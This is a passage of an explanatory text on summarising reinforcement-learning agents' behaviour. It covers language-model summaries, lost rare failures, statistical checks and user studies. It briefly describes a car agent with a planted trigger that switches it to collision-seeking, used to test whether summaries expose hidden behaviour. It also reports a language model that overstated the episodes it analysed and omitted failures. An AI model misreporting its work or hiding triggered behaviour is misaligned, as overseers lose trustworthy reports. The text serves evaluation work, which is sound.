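*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) objects that summaries based on clustering often come from limited data and usually lack a formal check against the agent's decisions. The second criticism is less fair to CAPS. McCalmon and colleagues measured how often the diagram and the agent chose the same action, but this measure gives little weight to rare situations.

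### How SySLLM writes a summary

Text can state a pattern directly, so the viewer doesn't have to infer it from clips or arrows. SySLLM, the method described in *From Actions to Words*, uses a language model to write such a text. It doesn't start from selected trajectories. Instead, it samples whole episodes and leaves the language model to decide which patterns are worth mentioning:

1. Run the finished agent. The researchers recorded 50 episodes for each agent in MiniGrid, a set of small grid tasks, and five in Crafter, a longer survival game similar to Minecraft.
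2. Use fixed rules to write a caption for each observation and action. For example, a caption might describe a locked door ahead and a key to the left, followed by "move forward".
3. Store the captions in order in a text buffer, along with the reward and episode number.
4. If the buffer is too long for the language model, split it into parts that fit. Summarise each part, then summarise the summaries, and repeat if necessary.
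5. Add a description of the task and instructions for the summary, and have the model write several candidate texts.
6. Turn each candidate into an embedding and choose the one at the median distance from their centre.

The language model can only summarise what the captions describe. If the captioning rules for a warehouse robot leave out its speed, the model can't detect that the robot turns too fast.

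For the last step, let $\phi(T_i)$ be the embedding of candidate $T_i$. With $K$ candidates, the centre and the distances from it are

$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(T_i),\qquad d_i=\lVert\phi(T_i)-c\rVert$$

SySLLM ranks the candidates by how close their embeddings are to the centre of all the embeddings, nearest first, and takes the one at rank $K/2$. For example, four texts with embeddings A (1, 1), B (2, 1), C (3, 3) and D (6, 3) have their centre at (3, 2), and their distances from it are 2.24, 1.41, 1 and 3.16. C is nearest and B is second, so SySLLM chooses B. An earlier version by Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used ten candidates and took the fifth nearest.

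The middle text is meant to be a compromise, since texts near the centre tend to be general and those further out contain more specific details. But distance from the centre doesn't measure accuracy, so if most candidates contain the same mistake, the chosen text probably will too. And if only D mentions that the agent sometimes drops its key, the reader never learns about it.

### How well the texts matched the agents

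To test the summaries, the researchers had six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning describe eight agents, with three students for each agent. The researchers then broke the summaries and the students' descriptions into separate points and compared them. A full match counted as 1 and a partial match as 0.5.

The SySLLM texts covered about 84% of the points the experts had made (average recall 0.840), and the experts accepted about 84% of the points in the texts (average precision 0.839). They rejected, for example, the point that an agent "frequently checks for walls". The language model was OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo, which was several generations old when the paper appeared at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. A newer model might well make fewer mistakes.

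The experts watched only a 120-second video of each agent, while the language model received captions from 50 episodes, or five in Crafter. The experts could therefore reject a true statement about something they had not seen. If neither they nor the model noticed a rare failure, omitting it from the summary would not affect the scores. The experts also noticed different things, and recall for one agent ranged from 0.50 to 0.92 depending on whose description the researchers used.

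The paper's comparison with performance data is weaker evidence. For example, the paper cites one agent's 100% success rate to support the claim that the agent consistently jumps a gap in the lava. That rate shows that the agent got past the lava, but MiniGrid has no jumping action.

In a separate study, 192 people watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then compared a SySLLM text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Of the participants, 75.5% preferred the text, which also received higher ratings for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. However, they had just watched a video of the agent, so a text offered them something new in a way that more clips could not.

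The second task measured understanding more directly by giving participants either a text or clips and asking them to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. Still, people who read the text were significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent.

The wording of the texts may have contributed to this result. The goal-directed agent had a wide view of the grid and the short-sighted agent a narrow one, but the published texts describe both agents' decisions as "heavily influenced by" their immediate field of vision. The text for the goal-directed agent adds that it has to move closer to distant objects to detect them, although Admoni and colleagues describe it as able to see every cell in front of it.

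Several participants liked the texts because they explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model received only captions, actions, rewards and a description of the task, not the agent's Q-values or network. Its explanations were therefore guesses, and a summary should present them as such.

### How a rare failure disappears

The same text for the goal-directed agent reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck and mentions no failed episodes, but the agent failed to open the door in 7% of 500 test episodes. At that rate, a sample of 50 episodes would contain three or four failures on average, with only about a 3% chance of containing none. The model also wrote that it had analysed 70 episodes instead of 50, perhaps because the prompt gave 70 as the maximum number of steps.

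This version of SySLLM had no recursive step, so the failures disappeared in a single round of summarising. Recursion creates more chances to lose them. Suppose the warehouse robot's collisions occur in episodes 31 and 77, and we divide the 100 episodes into ten batches of ten. The summaries of the fourth and eighth batches may each mention one collision, while the other eight mention none. SySLLM's prompt asks for inconsistencies as well as recurring patterns, but a model given these ten summaries could still easily conclude that the robot avoids obstacles reliably.

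If an event has a 70% chance of staying in the summary each round, it has a 49% chance of remaining after two rounds and a 34% chance after three. SySLLM also chooses among candidate texts in every round, so it may discard the only one that mentions the event.

The merged summary may include an event but get its frequency wrong. If collisions appear in two of ten batches, the model could write that they happen 20% of the time when the real rate is 2%.

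Newer language models have also been used for repeated summarising. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out how negotiating agents' behaviour changes during training. The model first condenses each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 10,000. It then condenses each batch of 36 summaries into one of about 10,000 tokens, which leaves fewer than 300 tokens per trajectory. Finally, a language model generates hypotheses from the 50 batch summaries.

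Two features of this design help preserve unusual events. The first prompt includes a specific request for anomalous behaviour, and the summaries keep their batch numbers, so a reader knows roughly where to look. But the reader still has to search the 36 trajectories in that batch.

### Linking each sentence to its trajectories

A stronger safeguard is to attach episode numbers to every sentence in every round of summarising. SySLLM's buffer already stores these numbers. When two sentences are merged, a program can combine their episode lists and count the episodes, so the language model never has to calculate a frequency. The table shows the result for the warehouse robot.

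| Sentence | Frequency | Linked clip |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the shortest route. | 70 of 100 episodes | Episode 12 |
| It takes a longer route. | 20 of 100 | Episode 45 |
| It turns late at the junction but stops in time. | 8 of 100 | Episode 63 |
| It turns late at the junction and hits a shelf. | 2 of 100 | Episodes 31 and 77 |

If the model drops the last sentence, the program will find that no sentence refers to episodes 31 and 77. It can then add them to the summary or flag them for a person to watch. This also works when one episode supports several sentences, because the program checks for missing episodes instead of adding up the percentages.

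A summary could pass this check with one general sentence. If the model wrote "the robot delivers goods around the warehouse" and linked it to all 100 episodes, every episode would have a reference. The program should therefore keep its own list of failures, based on the simulator's records of collisions and unfinished tasks, and require a specific sentence for each kind of failure.

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) takes this division of labour further. It uses a language model only to interpret the user's question, while other software summarises the numerical data. Its explanations can also be converted into rules and tested. This approach reduces the risk of invented patterns, but it can report only patterns that the software is designed to find.

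Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each pattern in a text with clips that demonstrate it, which could reduce invented claims and make the text easier to understand. A reader could then check a surprising sentence by watching its clips. The reader can confirm from a clip that something happened, but needs the full list of episodes to check how often it happened.

Another option is to let people ask questions. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use five language-model agents to choose an explanation tool, run it and report the answer. They tested the system on an agent that controls four connected water tanks. Users can ask what would have happened under a different policy, and no fixed summary could fully anticipate such questions. But a warehouse manager who has never heard of the two collisions may not think to ask about them, so the first text they read still needs to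 mention them.

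## Checking a summary before relying on it

A reader can use episode numbers to trace each sentence of a summary back to its recordings, but not to find behaviour that nobody recorded. The pool of recordings is therefore the first thing to check, followed by the stability of the selection, any claims about influence and the accuracy of the summary's statements. Tests with people come last because they cost the most.

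### Whether the pool is large enough

Suppose an agent fails in a share $p$ of its episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance that $n$ of them include at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of 2%, five random clips show a failure with probability $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of episodes required for a chance $c$ of recording a failure:

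$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $c=0.95$, the right-hand side is 148.3, so it takes 149 episodes to have a 95% chance of recording at least one failure. A viewer would have to watch that many random clips for the same chance of seeing one, which is a good reason to search the pool for failures instead.

A pool without failures can still come from an agent that fails fairly often. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean trials as $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. The limit is 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. A summary fails the check if it calls a robot safe because of 20 clean episodes, since the robot could still fail about one time in seven. A small number of failures also leaves the rate uncertain. Two collisions in the warehouse robot's 100 episodes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to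 7%.

These calculations are too optimistic if the episodes resemble each other. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. If all 149 episodes start at the same loading bay, they may not include a failure that happens only at the charging point.

Recording ordinary episodes is an impractical way to find very rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied simulated humanoids that had to stay standing. A typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of recording a fall would take about 330,000 episodes, more than the 300,000 used to train it. They trained a network to predict failures from the starting position, using records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. Starting episodes from the positions the network rated most dangerous typically produced a fall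 within 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, the same method found a crash within five episodes instead of 1,000. The method works only if earlier versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final one.

A summary can include failures from such a search, but their frequency needs correcting. For example, if half of the search episodes start with a heavy load but only 10% do in normal use, each heavy-load failure should count as 0.2 of a failure.

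### Whether the selection is stable

The next check is to repeat the selection with different random seeds, numbers of clusters and similarity measures, changing one at a time. A simple measure of the overlap between two summaries $A$ and $B$ is the number of clips they share, divided by the number of different clips in both together:

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two five-clip summaries share three clips, their overlap is 3/7, or 0.43, because three of the seven distinct clips appear in both. Two random selections of five from a pool of 100 would share 0.25 clips on average.

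Low overlap is not always a problem. The warehouse robot has 70 routine episodes, and it hardly matters which one a viewer sees, so it helps to compare the kinds of behaviour as well as the clips. Suppose 20 repeated selections of three clips include a near miss every time, a routine trip 19 times, a detour 11 times and a collision 10 times. The near miss and the routine trip are stable choices, but the choice between a detour and a collision is nearly random. The editor should then include both or state that the choice was arbitrary.

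A stable selection can still be a bad one. Always showing the first five episodes would give an overlap of 1, but in the Pac-Man experiments the opening clips misled people badly.

### Whether influence exceeds that of random data

A summary that includes training trajectories for their influence needs the control that Deshmukh and colleagues did not report, a comparison with random groups of the same size. If the warehouse robot stops braking at the junction when retrained without 30 recordings of collisions, the editor should retrain it several more times, each time without 30 random recordings that contain about as many steps in total. If $b$ of $m$ random removals have at least as large an effect, the probability of getting such a result by chance is about

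$$\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If the robot keeps braking after all 19 random removals, the figure is 1/20, or 5%. If it stops braking after seven of them, the figure is 8/20, or 40%, and there is no particular reason to include the collisions in the summary.

The largest of eight effects will often look impressive by chance, so an editor who tests eight groups and reports the most influential should compare its effect with the largest effect among eight random groups, redrawn many times. Retraining without the chosen group under several random seeds would also show whether the effect is consistent.

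### Whether the statements hold in new episodes

After finishing a text or a set of captions, an editor can check it by recording new episodes and testing each statement against them. The statements in the table are about the warehouse robot.

| Statement | What to count in new episodes | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the shortest route in 70% of episodes | Trips by the shortest route | 50 of 100 |
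| It turns late only when it carries a heavy load | Late turns with and without a load | Several late turns without a load |
| It never hits people | Episodes with a person in the way | There were none, so the episodes tested nothing |
| It is cautious | Nothing, until someone defines caution | No possible result would count against it |

The number of new episodes limits how precise this check can be. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), it takes about 100 rollouts to measure a success rate to within ten percentage points. Checking the third statement also requires counting how often the situation arose, because 1,000 episodes in an empty warehouse can't be used to test how the agent behaves around people.

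A statement about the agent's reasons is harder to test. Milani and colleagues warn against plausible explanations that have no basis in the agent's decision-making, because they may increase trust without justification. To test a statement that the robot slows down because it sees a person, the editor can remove the person from the simulation and check whether the robot still slows down.

### Planting a known behaviour

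Checking a summary against new episodes can expose a false statement but may not reveal an omission that nobody thought to look for. One way to test for omissions is to build a known behaviour into an agent, run the whole selection procedure on that agent and check whether the behaviour appears in the summary.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a test of this kind with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects varied, high-stakes moments. A simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car just below it on the screen, then switched to a policy that tried to cause collisions. Thirteen graduate students who knew about the collisions had to identify the trigger. Five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and eight used a tool that finds clips matching a query, such as those that start in a certain lane.

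Four of the five clip viewers had listed the right trigger after two example videos, but three of them later replaced it with a vaguer answer. One of the five ended up giving the exact trigger, compared with four of the eight who used the query tool. The groups are too small to establish which tool is better. Still, the viewers' complaint points to a weakness of choosing clips by importance, because the clips tended to show moments close to a crash and did not always include the trigger, which came earlier.

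A planted behaviour has to be subtle, or people will notice it without a summary. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) tried making agents blind to different parts of Space Invaders, but many of these flaws were too easy to spot. The flawed agent it finally used scored almost as well as a normal one and looked no different to people watching it play.

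To test a behaviour summary, it would make sense to plant the same behaviour at several frequencies, such as 20%, 5% and 1% of episodes, and to include some unaltered agents. The results would show how rare a behaviour can be before the summary misses it, and how often people report a flaw that isn't there. A summary that reveals late braking might still miss a different kind of fault.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose going further and measuring whether an explanation helps to repair the agent. Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, has no results yet. It will use faults such as a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, or a traffic-light controller that was trained on quiet roads and then put to work in the rush hour. A language-model coding agent will receive an explanation and try to fix the fault. Its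 score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

where the three terms are the performance of the repaired, broken and fault-free agents. If these are 85, 40 and 100, the score is 0.75. If the coding agent reaches 70 without any explanation, it scores 0.5, so the explanation is worth 0.25. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. HIGHLIGHTS is on their list of methods, though not among the first they plan to test. They also acknowledge that an explanation which helps a language model may not help a person.

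### Testing a summary on people

A summary can be accurate and still be of no use to anyone. A later survey by Milani and colleagues covered 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, and only 16 of them included user studies. The task in such a study should match what the summary is for:

- In a prediction task, people say what the agent will do in situations they haven't seen. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that predicting a single action is easy to score but may be easy to guess, and that one action reveals little about a long episode. Scoring by the reward lost is fairer than counting exact matches, since some wrong answers are nearly right.
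- In an agent-choice task, people pick the better of two agents. The pairs should include some that are hard to tell apart.
- In an intervention task, people decide when to take over. They need to be free not to intervene and should pay a price when they do, or the study will miss false alarms. Solomon and colleagues ended their study of policy updates with a related decision. Participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, and their bonus depended on the score.

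One group should see random clips with the same total viewing time as the summary. Without this group, a benefit from watching the agent for longer could look like a benefit of the selection method. Different participants should see different random sets, and the selection method should run several times, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky clip. Gyevnar and Towers recommend another group that gets no explanation, to show what people can guess unaided.

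Many studies are too small to detect whether selected clips help people more than random ones. Suppose 60% of people choose the right agent after random clips and 75% after selected ones. With one answer per person, a study needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More questions per person would help, but one person's answers tend to be alike, and the analysis must allow for that. The summary fails this check if its viewers do no better than people who saw random clips, even if both groups do better than guessing.

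### An experiment on accuracy and ratings

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents with four goals in the game Ms. Pac-Man: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as fast as possible. They gave 100 people explanations of the agents' behaviour in particular situations and asked which of the four goals each agent had. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

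| Explanation | Correct | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video, a short recording of behaviour, did best by a wide margin. This is encouraging for methods that show trajectories, although each video explained one situation and not the agent as a whole. The second-best result, from expected rewards, is less impressive than it looks. In 50.5% of cases, people correctly identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but it was the only agent with negative rewards, so they needed only to notice the minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%. Checking the results for each question is therefore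 worthwhile, because one easy question can raise the average.

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, though their answers with the description were barely better than guessing. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers with the description, and about 28% of those 220 were right. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident. Knowing which of these patterns applies to a new summary requires measuring accuracy.

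The study has several weaknesses, most of which Towers and colleagues acknowledge. Four questions per explanation is very few, there were no attention checks after the start, and some participants found the instructions confusing. There was also no group without an explanation, although the description of the next action is close to no explanation.

Ratings were a poor guide in other studies too. In Pac-Man, better clips made people more accurate but not more confident. Most people preferred SySLLM's texts to clips, though the texts didn't help them match agents more accurately. In Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger study, the type of summary had no significant overall effect on confidence, despite large differences in how well people judged the agents. A summary with no failures may well seem clearer than one that includes a confusing crash. Ratings can still indicate whether people would be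 willing to use a summary.

### Cherry-picking and what to disclose

A developer can make a poor agent look good in a summary without faking anything. Suppose a robot fails in 20% of its episodes. Five clips from randomly chosen episodes will show no failures 33% of the time. A developer who draws five such sets and keeps the best-looking one has an 86% chance of finding a set without failures, and can truthfully say that the clips were chosen at random. The developer can get many more chances by trying different clusterings, thresholds and similarity measures. This kind of selection can also be unintentional. For example, a developer might reject a clip as "unclear" because the robot does something odd in it.

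A critic can cherry-pick too. In the Frogger study, people underestimated the best agent when they saw only its lowest-value or least certain moments.

The best protection is to fix the pool, the method and the random seed before anyone watches the clips, preferably with someone outside the project choosing the seed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a similar precaution in robot testing, where one team ran its trials in random order so that the people running them didn't know which policy they were watching.

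The summary should also come with enough information for a reader to judge what it leaves out. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the types of failure, how often each occurred and what it looked like, with images and videos. The table gives a fuller list of what to report with a three-clip summary of the warehouse robot.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool | 100 simulated episodes of the finished policy, with random starting points and no people present |
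| Criterion | Coverage weighted by stakes, with a collision set at 10 and a routine trip at 1 |
| Budget | Three clips of 20 seconds |
| Discarded groups | Collisions (episodes 31 and 77) |
| Frequencies | 70 routine trips, 20 detours, 8 near misses and 2 collisions |
| Attempts | Four similarity measures tried; one of them replaced the near miss with a collision |

The row for discarded groups is probably the most useful to a sceptical reader, who can ask to see episodes 31 and 77. Including it also takes the editor almost no work, because the selection program already has the list.
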